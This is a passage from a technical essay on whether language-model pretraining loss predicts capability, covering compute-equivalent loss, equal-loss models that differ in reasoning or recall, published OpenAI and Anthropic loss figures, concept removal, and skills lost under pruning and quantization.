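Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes several changes around that time, including more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure used unusual programming problems, which models had to solve within five attempts and without outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such problems. If so, the gains of those years were mostly in the skills that developers trained.

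Then loss began to fall much faster. For the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is 7.1 times as steep as the first. Broad capability scores did not accelerate to match. Nostalgebraist reads the index as showing that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024 and then stayed on roughly the same line.

One fairly ordinary explanation for the bend comes from the LessWrong user gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A model from around March 2026 fits the timing, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described it as two years of research coming to fruition. OpenAI also credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute,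 and less to automation.

The relation between loss and capability therefore failed over two shorter periods. In one, capability began to improve faster but loss did not fall any faster. In the other, the fall in loss sped up far more than the gain in capability. These episodes rule out a fixed ratio between nats and capability, even within one company and on one test text. They don't show that pretraining loss is irrelevant. The capability index has no natural unit, so a point on it may not represent the same amount of ability at different levels. Capability also depends on reinforcement learning, which may have contributed more in one period than the other.

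### Small compared with what?

A rise of 0.01 nats is about 1 per cent of OpenAI's total loss and 4 per cent of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model. Researchers often prefer to express the rise as a compute-equivalent loss, which is how much training compute a developer would have to remove to cause the same increase.

The calculation assumes that reducible loss follows a power law. Write R for the reducible loss, C for training compute, and A and α for constants fitted to a family of models:

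R = A · C^(−α)

Suppose an alteration raises the loss by *d*. Some smaller amount of compute, C′, would have produced a model whose reducible loss was R + *d* from the start. Dividing one equation by the other removes A:

C′ / C = (1 + d/R)^(−1/α)

The compute-equivalent loss is the share of compute lost, 1 − C′/C. With an exponent α of 0.05, the power 1/α is 20, so even a small proportional change in reducible loss has a large effect. If reducible loss is 0.5, a rise of 0.01 is a change of 2 per cent. C′/C is then 1.02 to the power −20, or about 0.67, so the alteration is equivalent to losing about a third of the compute. If reducible loss is only 0.1, the same rise is a change of 10 per cent and is equivalent to losing about 85 per cent of the compute.

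| Rise in loss | α = 0.05, R = 0.5 | α = 0.05, R = 0.1 | α = 0.15, R = 0.5 | α = 0.15, R = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4% | 18% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.002 | 8% | 33% | 3% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 85% | 12% | 47% |

The percentages are shares of training compute, and they are the same in bits or nats as long as the rise *d* and the reducible loss R use the same unit. For small rises, the share is roughly *d*/(αR), so it doubles if R halves. An increase that would have been unimportant for an early model can therefore amount to a large share of training compute for a model close to the floor.

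The compute needed to halve the reducible loss depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, it takes about a million times as much compute. Arora and Goyal estimate that each halving takes ten times the data and a model ten times as large, which implies a hundred times the compute and an exponent of 0.15. The smaller exponent appears in early scaling studies that fitted a power law to the entire loss, without subtracting a floor. Applying it to a small reducible loss probably overstates the compute needed.

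OpenAI's figures provide a rough check. If the floor were 0.66 nats, as in our earlier illustration, reducible loss would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.10 between GPT-3.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76. That drop is equivalent to using about 2,900 times as much compute if the exponent is 0.15, and more than 20 billion times as much if it is 0.05. The second figure is hard to believe even with large improvements in training methods, so either the exponent is higher than 0.05 for this text or the floor is well below 0.66. A plot of OpenAI's losses against training compute, which Raschka would like to see, would help settle this.

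With the same assumed floor, removing the concept worth 0.002 bits per token would raise loss as much as cutting training compute by 9 per cent if the exponent is 0.15, or by 24 per cent if it is 0.05. That increase is less than 0.2 per cent of the total loss. A developer could honestly describe the removal as trivial when comparing it with total loss, or as a substantial waste of the training budget when comparing it with compute.

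### Judging sparse autoencoders

OpenAI researchers adopted this measure to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's internal activity into many understandable features. One way to test an autoencoder is to replace part of the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue. If the reconstruction misses something the model uses, the loss rises.

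Researchers had often reported the result as a share of "loss recovered", which compares the rise in loss with the rise caused by setting the same activity to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues objected in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that setting the activity to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction seems good by comparison. They asked instead how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss.

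The paper's largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations. When its reconstruction replaced those activations, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By the formula above, this corresponds to a rise in reducible loss of about 12 per cent if the exponent is 0.05, or 41 per cent if it is 0.15. Either rise could look modest as a share of the total loss, which also includes the irreducible part.

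The result is a useful warning against dismissing small increases in loss, but the restated figure is still an average. A version of GPT-4 trained with 10 per cent of the compute would have the familiar faults of a weaker model, such as vaguer knowledge and less reliable reasoning. GPT-4 with an imperfect reconstruction inside it keeps the original model's parameters but has an unfamiliar kind of error. It could be better than the weaker model at some tasks and much worse at others. The two models have the same average prediction loss, but their abilities would still need to be tested.

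### Why the slope may not apply to one concept

A slope fitted to whole models measures how much capability changes as loss falls alongside the usual mix of improvements in grammar, factual knowledge, reasoning and later training. Removing one concept is a much more specific change, so the slope may not predict its effect on capability.

In Michaud and colleagues' account of separate skills, a model trained with less compute lacks the rarest ones. With their measured exponent, the thousandth most common skill is needed about 1,800 times as often as the millionth. If each skill saves the same number of bits where it applies, removing only the thousandth raises the average loss as much as removing about 1,800 skills ranked near the millionth. Two models could therefore have the same loss when one has many small gaps in obscure subjects because it was trained less, and the other has a single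 gap that people run into far more often than any one of those.

The two could affect test scores very differently. Huang and colleagues' slope predicts that a rise of 0.002 bits per token will lower the average over 12 tests by about 0.1 points. If only one of the tests depends on the concept, a fall of 1.3 points on that test would lower the average by the same amount. If none of them does, the average would not change, even if a chemist or a network engineer could no longer use the model for work that depended on the concept.

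## Can models with the same loss differ in capability?

Two models can have the same average loss and still make their errors in different places. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to train models to the same loss and then compare them on other tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) did this with artificial text generated by sources such as a random grammar and a restricted version of Meta's language model OPT. The researchers could calculate the true probability of every token, so they knew the irreducible loss exactly. They trained networks of up to 730 million parameters until the loss almost reached it.

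Models this close to the lowest possible loss all give nearly the true probabilities, so their losses can hardly differ. The researchers compared the models by fine-tuning them on a new task or by training a simple classifier on their internal features. One task was to identify a grammatical category in the hidden structure of a sentence. Accuracy kept rising when pretraining continued after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models trained with an added objective designed to harm their later performance did worse, even though their loss was the same.

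### Many networks, one set of predictions

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a large network can produce the same probabilities using many different sets of internal features. The loss is the same for all of them, so the training algorithm determines which set the network learns. Researchers call the algorithm's tendency to favor some sets over others its implicit bias.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the parameters after each small batch of text, and the random choice of batches adds noise to every adjustment. Liu and colleagues prove that, among solutions with the lowest possible loss, this noise pushes the network towards flat ones, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. In their experiments, which used a related algorithm, flatter models also did better on new tasks. For a simple artificial language of nested brackets, they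 prove that the flattest model learns the most useful features.

A look-up table that stores the correct probabilities for every context would have the lowest possible loss. But a classifier trained on those probabilities did worse than one trained on the internal features of a real network, which apparently contain useful information that the probabilities don't.

Springer and colleagues later found that longer pretraining made models more sensitive to changes in their parameters. Their models' loss was still well above the floor, so the two results concern different stages of training. In both cases, more sensitive models did worse in fine-tuning.

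The 2022 experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used small networks that filled in blanks in simplified text, whereas today's leading models predict the next token of real text and remain above the floor. The result is also limited to differences that appear after further training. Two models at the floor give the same probabilities, so someone who only prompted them would get the same answers from both. Above the floor, models with equal loss can also differ in their answers, as in our earlier example of one model that is good at arithmetic and another that is good at verse.

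### Storing facts and working things out

Newer experiments suggest that real models can differ in a similar way, with some better at recalling facts and others at reasoning. More parameters give a model more room to store facts, while more computation per token lets it carry out more steps before it answers. Developers usually increase both when they build a larger model, but some designs increase only one.

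*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of computation from that of parameter count by running text through the same layers several times. A model that uses 4 layers six times does as much computation per token as a 24-layer model, but has only a sixth as many parameters in its layers. On artificial reasoning problems, repeating layers worked almost as well as adding new ones. A model that used a single layer 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. A model with 12 separate layers scored 100 per cent, and one that used a single layer once scored zero.

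The researchers then trained looped language models on 250 billion tokens of general text and compared them with a 24-layer model of about a billion parameters. The looped models had higher perplexity and were worse at recalling facts, but on mathematics word problems and other reasoning tests they came much closer to the larger model and sometimes beat it. Among versions saved during training that had equal loss, the looped models were better at reasoning and about as good at recalling facts. Much of the larger model's advantage in loss therefore probably came from facts it had room to store.

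Saunshi and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit without reusing layers, by adding a training penalty that encouraged the layers of an ordinary model to resemble one another. The penalty improved reasoning and left perplexity unchanged, so it is a more direct example of models with the same loss differing in ability.

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts gives the model more parameters without more computation per token, which is the opposite of what looping does. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many such models, with 8 to 256 experts per layer, on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of which were mathematics.

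Adding experts to mixture-of-experts models while keeping the computation per token fixed lowered loss on both the training text and held-out text. Scores rose steadily on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, scores improved at first and then stalled or got worse. The strict scoring of final answers doesn't explain this, because the models' loss on the correct solutions also fell and then rose, even as their average loss kept falling.

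Nakamura and colleagues found that, at equal training loss, models that sent each token to more experts were better at mathematics. Mathematical reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this training set, while factual recall kept improving in larger models. Neither reinforcement learning with GRPO nor more computation when answering removed these differences. This gives some reason to think that a weakness hidden by the average loss can survive later training, though they tested only a few tasks.

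In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) compared a deep, narrow model with a shallower one whose layers were twice as wide. Both had about 3 billion parameters and were trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a significantly lower training loss, but the two had almost the same average score on 14 tests (52.2 for the wide model and 52.3 for the deep one). The deep model did better on GSM8K (38.1 to 35.3) and on MMLU's exam questions. The wide model did better on most of the common-sense tests and on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, which is very similar to next-token prediction.

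The learning rate may explain much of this result, which looks like another trade-off between reasoning and ordinary prediction. The deep model's peak learning rate was twice the wide model's. When Chen and Wei trained the same deep design at the lower rate, it scored only 31.1 on GSM8K, below the wide model. Nakamura and colleagues also found that changing the learning rate or the initial parameters could produce differences between recall and reasoning similar to those from adding experts.

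In a cleaner comparison, Chen and Wei kept the depth, data and learning rate the same and changed only how each layer combines its output with its input. The new design had a slightly higher training loss than the standard one but a better average score (50.5 versus 49.5). Its GSM8K score was almost the same, and most of its gains came from exam and common-sense questions. So the simple view that parameters lower the loss by storing facts while computation supplies the reasoning doesn't explain every case.

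### Better results from a worse average

Developers can also change the training objective so that a model predicts some words better and others worse. In the synonym experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, this improved results on factual tests but left overall perplexity about 1 to 2 points higher than ordinary further training on the same text did.

The models might have improved only because the new objective put more emphasis on nouns, verbs and adjectives. To test this, the researchers trained other models with the ordinary objective but gave those words more weight. They then compared pairs of models with about the same overall perplexity. The models trained with the extra weighting were better at predicting the exact word in the text, but sentence similarity ratings based on the synonym-trained models' internal features matched people's ratings more closely. This shows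 that models with equal average loss can represent meaning differently, although rating sentence similarity is very different from planning or proving something.

In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) developed the idea with a fixed list of 9,061 concepts, each a set of words that can replace one another in some contexts. They further trained nine models from three families, adding a reward at only about one position in 500 for giving probability to the right concept. Average scores on four sets of science questions were 0.5 to 1.9 points higher than after ordinary further training, while common-sense scores were about the same.

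The new objective increased the loss by a surprisingly large amount. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, overall perplexity was 19.31, compared with 17.85 after ordinary further training. The difference is 0.113 bits per token, more than 50 times the value of the concept in our earlier example. On the kind of words the new objective targeted, perplexity fell from 1,015 to 369, a reduction of about 1.5 bits per occurrence. But such words made up only about one in 1,900 tokens of the held-out text, so this lowered the average loss by less than 0.001 bits per token. The increase in loss on the rest of the text was more than 100 times as large.

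The rise in loss was not itself beneficial. As a control, Zheng and Shani replaced the synonyms with unrelated words. This raised the same Llama model's perplexity further, to 19.88, and the control generally did worse on the science questions across the nine models. In another experiment, they gave more weight to the exact word at the targeted positions, and test scores were similar to those with synonyms. The extra weight on informative words may therefore have mattered more than the synonyms. The tests also covered only a few kinds of task, so worse prediction elsewhere could have damaged untested skills.

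### Loss before reinforcement learning

The largest known differences in capability at nearly equal loss come from commercial models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pretraining losses of the company's Claude models in reply to OpenAI's disclosure of its own. He compared both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The following figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his essay by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

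| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can't be compared. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one, so the capability scores are most useful for comparing models from the same company.

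GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan used this comparison to argue against OpenAI's proposal that companies agree on a limit for pretraining loss, because such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

These figures are possible because companies measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't determine a model's final capability. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as a way to draw out abilities that pretraining has already created.

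GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had similar losses but different later training, so comparing them doesn't show that an increase in loss is harmless. To show that, a developer would have to raise the loss of one model, give it and the original the same later training, and find no difference in capability. The closest comparison in the table is between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, since neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats lower and its score was 10 points higher, but the models also differed in size and age, so the lower loss may not explain all of the gain.

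Over the long term, Anthropic's newer models have scored higher as their loss has fallen, but there are exceptions. Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9. By November, the company's strongest internal model had a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. But an internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but also a slightly lower score (175.8 versus 177.4).

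According to 机器之心, Kaplan also says a developer could raise a model's measured loss without making the finished product worse, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by testing the model on text formatted differently from the training text. A small increase can therefore be an artefact of how the developer trained or tested the model. But Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning may partly compensate for a weaker predictor by teaching it to work in more steps, but this wouldn't help when the model has to answer immediately.

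### When equal loss does mean equal capability

There is also evidence that models with equal loss usually have similar abilities. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that the pretraining data determines how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on others. *Small-Scale Experiments* summarises their result as showing that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the data stays the same, even if the models differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer.

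If the relation held exactly, a researcher could compare two designs by their loss alone, without testing every skill. *Small-Scale Experiments* uses it this way to draw conclusions from models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, and calls it the "perplexity–capability correspondence". But the paper assumes the correspondence, so it provides little independent evidence for it. It also limits its method to research that changes the model and keeps the data fixed, and says that research on data probably needs other techniques.

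The data could have this effect because it determines which patterns are common. If every model learns the most useful patterns first, as Michaud and colleagues propose, two models with the same loss on the same data will have learned much the same things. Du and colleagues found that models trained on the same data performed equally well at equal loss, which fits this account.

Some of the apparent counterexamples don't conflict with this result. Reinforcement learning takes place after the loss is measured, and the synonym experiments changed the training objective. The looped and mixture-of-experts models are harder to reconcile with it, because within each experiment the researchers used the same data and ordinary pretraining, yet the models differed in reasoning at equal loss. The Mamba models were also trained on the same text as the Pythia models and had slightly lower perplexity,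 but they did much worse on Jelassi and colleagues' phone-book test. Loss therefore can't correspond exactly to capability for every skill.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the effects are small. A trend fitted across models with very different losses can be accurate even if two models with the same loss differ by a few points on a mathematics test. That difference is unimportant for predicting how a much larger model will perform, but very important for checking whether a particular change damaged a particular skill.

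The results probably also depend on which designs are compared. Looping layers or adding experts changes the ratio of a model's computation to its parameters, which stays roughly the same when a model is simply made larger. Mamba doesn't use attention. Changes like these seem more likely than a change of size or tokenizer to make models with equal loss differ in capability, although none of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

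Two models of similar design that are trained on the same data to the same loss will probably have similar abilities, though their scores on individual tests may differ by a few points. Larger differences are more likely on skills that depend on a mechanism one of the models lacks.

### Removing a concept changes the data

The correspondence between loss and capability requires the training data to stay fixed, so a developer who filters that data to remove a concept can't rely on it. Which documents the developer deletes matters more than how many. Deleting a tenth of them at random leaves nearly the same mix of patterns, while deleting every document about virology may remove far less text but gives the model less opportunity to learn that subject.

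More training can then hide the difference. Suppose that filtering removes the concept worth 0.002 bits per token in our earlier example. With the floor of 0.66 nats assumed earlier and a scaling exponent of 0.15, about 10 per cent more training compute would restore the original average loss by slightly improving the model's predictions on the remaining data. The filtered and unfiltered models would then have equal loss, but only the unfiltered one would have learned the concept.

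The developer's choice of test text can also hide the difference. If they filter the test text the same way as the training text, it contains no passages that require the concept. The filtered model could then have the same loss as the original, or a lower one, without any extra training. Unfiltered test text would contain such passages, but averaging the loss over all the text would still dilute their effect.

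Mayilvahanan and colleagues' result concerns models that learned from the same data through ordinary pretraining. A model with a concept blocked after training doesn't meet this condition in any useful sense, even though its original training data is unchanged. The removal method adds a step that deliberately makes the model worse in chosen contexts, and any retraining afterwards may use different text.

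The developer could still use equal loss as a control by saving versions of the unfiltered model during training and choosing one whose loss on general text matches the filtered model's. If the filtered model is worse than that version at chemistry but equally good at history and programming, a general shortage of training can't easily explain the gap. Comparing the filtered model only with the final unfiltered model would mix the effect of the missing concept with the effect of slightly worse prediction overall.

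## Do compressed models lose skills that average loss does not show?

Two common ways to compress a language model are pruning and quantization. Pruning removes part of the network by setting individual weights (its numerical parameters) to zero or by deleting whole layers. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which rounds it to a nearby value.

Compression lets researchers measure the loss and skills of a single model before and after a change, unlike comparisons between separately trained models. Most of these researchers report loss as perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia text. A 10 per cent rise in perplexity is an increase in loss of 0.14 bits per token.

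### Early tests

By 2023, several methods could set half of a model's weights to zero with little apparent change in perplexity. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) checked what else compression changed in Vicuna, a family of open chatbots. They counted a compressed model as matching the original if its score fell by no more than 5 per cent.

Perplexity did not change significantly until pruning had removed 45 to 60 per cent of the weights. On questions about precise facts, several pruning methods still matched the original model with 20 to 25 per cent of the weights removed, but none did at 30 to 35 per cent. The wrong answers were still fluent. Skills that relied on the prompt survived more pruning. When the prompt included a document containing the answer, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna matched the original with about half its weights removed. Quantization generally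 did less harm than pruning, though even 8-bit weights reduced performance on the factual questions by 8 to 10 per cent.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, found almost the opposite pattern when they deleted whole layers. They removed a block of layers whose output was very similar to its input, then briefly trained the model further to repair the join. Llama-2-70B could lose more than 40 per cent of its layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions. When they removed more, the score dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. Average loss after the repair rose slowly and steadily as layers were removed, with no jump where the exam score collapsed.

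The early rise in loss reflected damage to other skills. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, began to fall as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. They suspected that deep layers might matter whenever a model has to write a long answer. But MMLU scores held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, so they concluded that deep layers probably matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

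### Financial questions

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on ten financial tasks. These included classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and numerical questions, most of which required the model to find figures in a report or table and calculate with them. The table shows average falls in score, excluding one classification task on which every model scored close to chance.

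| Method | Type | Rise in loss (bits per token) | Fall in classification (points) | Fall in numerical questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | quantization | 0.02 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | quantization | 0.05 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | quantization | 0.08 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Round-to-nearest | quantization | 0.14 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | pruning | 0.41 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | pruning | 1.33 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

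Ranking the methods by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by damage to classification. On numerical questions, the order also holds for five of the six methods. The exception is GPTQ, which had lower perplexity than AWQ but lost more than three times as many points. Perplexity was still a fair guide to severity, but someone using it to choose between these two mild methods for work with numbers would have chosen the worse one.

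The averages also hide single tasks on which the ranking of the methods reverses. On yes-or-no questions about gold-market headlines, SparseGPT lowered the score from 67.9 to 23.7, while Wanda lowered it only to 41.9 despite having almost twice the perplexity. On the sentiment task, SparseGPT lowered the score by 1.3 points and Wanda lowered it by 13.8.

Part of the difference between the two groups of tasks may come from how the researchers scored them. For classification, they compared the probabilities of the possible labels, while numerical questions required the model to write an answer of up to 2,048 tokens. The most heavily damaged version reached that limit on about 45 per cent of questions, mostly while repeating itself or going off topic, compared with typically fewer than 4 per cent for the original models. Some of the apparent loss of numerical skill was therefore an inability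 to finish answers. This doesn't explain GPTQ's misplacement, since the researchers used the same questions and scoring for every method.

All the methods except round-to-nearest use a sample of text to decide how to compress the model. Ye and colleagues first used Wikipedia text. When they switched to examples of the financial tasks, with no retraining, SparseGPT regained 8.6 of the 18.3 points it had lost on numerical questions. Ordinary web text brought no consistent improvement. The skills that survive pruning therefore depend partly on which sample is used.

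### Words a model can write but not define

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 small and medium-sized models at several levels of quantization, using the versions people download for home computers. They asked each model to use 429 rare English words in sentences and, separately, to define them. At the lowest common setting, about 2.6 bits per weight, most models with fewer than 2 billion parameters still used the words but could no longer define many of them.

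Granite-4.0-H-1B, for example, included the requested word 91 per cent of the time before quantization and 89 per cent after, but its rate of correct definitions fell from 84 to 48 per cent. The original model defined a dirge as a mournful song. The quantized one wrote that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, yet also wrote a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

Defining a word is harder than repeating one from the prompt, so general damage to the model might have produced the same gap. To check this, the researchers asked for definitions of 100 common words. Granite's score fell by 12 per cent on these, compared with a relative fall of 44 per cent on the rare words, and the fall on common words could have been chance. Scores also fell significantly more on rare words than on common ones in five of the other seven models below 2 billion parameters.

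Singh and colleagues then measured perplexity for nine sets of quantized files. Across the nine, the rise in perplexity at the lowest setting had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the share of definitions lost. Seven of them show how such a strong correlation can leave large errors:

| Model | Rise in loss (bits per token) | Rare-word definitions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-7B | 0.24 | none |
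| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.33 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 4% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 0.56 | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Unsloth version) | 0.95 | 44% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.25 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.29 | 67% |

A rank correlation reflects the order of the models but not the distances between them. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.0-H-1B are adjacent in the ranking, and their prediction losses rose by nearly the same amount, but Granite lost about twelve times as large a share of its definitions, probably because the larger Qwen model stored the words more securely. Granite and Llama-3.2-1B lost the same share, even though Llama's prediction loss rose by 0.39 bits more. With only nine cases, several of them broken or badly damaged, the correlation is weak evidence about mild compression.

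### Which skills fail first

These studies compare tasks with different scoring, which can create false differences. If a model's score falls from 70 to 60 per cent on questions with four choices, it has lost 10 of the 45 points it had above guessing, or 22 per cent. The same fall on questions without choices is a loss of 14 per cent. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, rechecked 13 published rankings of fragile skills. In nine, the gaps between skills shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same answer format.

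Wang and Bagci then ran their own tests on eight models, using 16 tasks in four answer formats. They damaged the models in four random ways, including adding noise to the weights and deleting layers, and also compressed them with Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. Within a model, short-answer skills failed in nearly the same order whatever the method. The typical correlation was 0.90 between kinds of random damage and 0.875 between random damage and compression.

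A skill survived more damage if the undamaged model gave the right answer a much higher probability than the most likely wrong one. Models lost facts with rare answers before facts with common ones. As damage increased, they first lost the ability to write an answer in a strict template, then to write it freely, and then to choose it from a list. In function calling, where a model writes an instruction for another program, 68 per cent of the errors caused by damage were formatting errors, and most of those outputs still contained the right instruction. A model can therefore fail a test of a skill mainly because it can no longer present its answer properly.

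The shared order is a reason to be cautious about Gromov and colleagues' conclusion. If deleting random layers and adding noise everywhere make the same short-answer skills fail first, a skill's early failure after a deletion doesn't prove that the deleted layers contained it. Wang and Bagci's result doesn't settle the question for mathematics, though, because longer tasks did not keep a consistent place in the order and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning.

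Other studies also disagree about how similar the order in which skills degrade is across models. Wang and Bagci found close agreement across models under the two pruning methods but almost none under GPTQ. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) measured loss separately on mathematics, code and question answering. Of the three skills, mild pruning harmed question answering least in the Qwen3 models, and one model's loss on those questions fell by 0.79 nats. In the Gemma-3 models, question answering suffered most. Loss and accuracy can change differently, which may explain some of the conflict with Wang and Bagci.

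Larger models usually lose less skill when compressed. On Ye and colleagues' numerical questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 11 points when pruned with Wanda, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost 41. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after similar damage to retrieval, the rest of the network restored a smaller share of the lost ability in larger models.

### Perplexity as an alarm

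Perplexity is most useful for detecting severe damage. Singh and colleagues found a quantized version of Qwen2.5-3B that produced only strings of digits and fragments of text. Its perplexity was 21,797, compared with 9 for the original. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied methods for rewriting single facts inside a model and found that one edit could ruin it. They produced versions of three models with perplexities from normal to around 50,000, and scores on various tasks generally fell as perplexity rose. They recommended using perplexity to detect drastic changes, but not as a precise measure of ability.

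Perplexity can also rank milder damage within one model. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, compared methods for rounding activations, the values that pass between layers, to four bits (six in a few versions). In 33 of 34 pairs of versions of the same model, the version with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy on factual questions answered from memory.

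The size of the rise in perplexity was a poorer guide to the loss of accuracy. With well-chosen settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 per cent while accuracy on these questions fell by 10 to 23 per cent. A given percentage change doesn't mean the same thing for perplexity as for accuracy, so these figures don't by themselves show that perplexity understates the damage. It is more informative that the losses were concentrated in questions the other models couldn't answer. Among questions that a model had originally answered correctly, the quantized version lost 43 to 51 per cent of those that none of the other three models in the study could answer, but only 6 to 9 per cent of those that all three could (for the weakest model, 43 and 19 per cent). When the model was given a short passage containing the answer, accuracy fell by at most 6 per cent.

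Sathyanarayanan and Xu also produced two damaged versions of Llama-3.2-3B with nearly equal loss, one with ordinary quantization error and the other with random noise of the same overall strength. Their perplexities were 8.84 and 8.94, a difference of 0.016 bits per token. Of the 777 factual questions that the original model answered correctly, the quantized version got 227 wrong and the noisy version got 506 wrong. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different models, because both versions came from the same network and were tested on the same questions.

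*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to track internal features of Gemma-2-2B. Storing the weights in 7 bits improved perplexity by about 6 per cent but degraded 18.7 per cent of the active features. This is weaker evidence of a lost skill, because damage to a feature needn't change the model's answers. The test also may not have reflected how well the model normally predicts text. The paper's lowest perplexity for the unquantized model was 46, whereas Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured about 9 for the same model on WikiText-2.

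### How small were these increases?

Compression researchers often call a loss increase negligible even when it is much larger than the increase from removing one concept. When Wang and Bagci used Wanda to set half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to zero, perplexity rose by 30 per cent. That is 0.38 bits per token, or 190 times the 0.002 bits that the concept in our earlier example was worth. Even the smallest increase in Ye and colleagues' table, for SmoothQuant, was 11 times the concept's value. That increase would be equivalent to losing about 18 per cent of training compute if the reducible loss were 0.5 nats and the scaling exponent 0.15.

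Over the range that researchers have tested, damage seems to shrink roughly in proportion to the loss increase. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that Llama-3.2-3B's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 5.9 points when loss rose by 0.10 bits per token, and by 11.6 points when it rose by 0.18 bits. In Ye and colleagues' table, numerical scores fell by between about 2 and 10 points for each 0.1 bits. If the same proportions held for smaller increases, a rise of 0.002 bits would lower scores by between 0.04 and 0.2 points, too little for these tests to detect. Huang and colleagues' slope across separately trained models gave a similar figure, about 0.1 points.

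That estimate applies better to very light compression of the same kind than to the removal of a concept. Pruning and quantization introduce errors throughout a network, and the knowledge that disappears first is mostly what the model stored least securely. Targeted erasure is aimed at a chosen subject, however securely it is stored, so it could remove a common concept that would have survived heavy pruning while leaving numerical skill and rare words untouched.

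## Does removing one concept damage other skills?

Removing a concept from a model can have three outcomes. The concept may be redundant, because the model doesn't use it or because other information in the network does the same job. The model may compensate, by recomputing the concept in a later layer or by learning during retraining to make the same predictions another way. Or other skills may depend on the concept, as they did in the earlier logarithm example, and get worse without it.

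| | Loss right after removal | Loss after retraining | Other skills after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant concept | about the same | about the same | about the same |
| Substitute found | higher, unless a later layer rebuilds the concept | about the same | mostly recover |
| Other skills depended on it | higher | still higher, perhaps only slightly | still worse |

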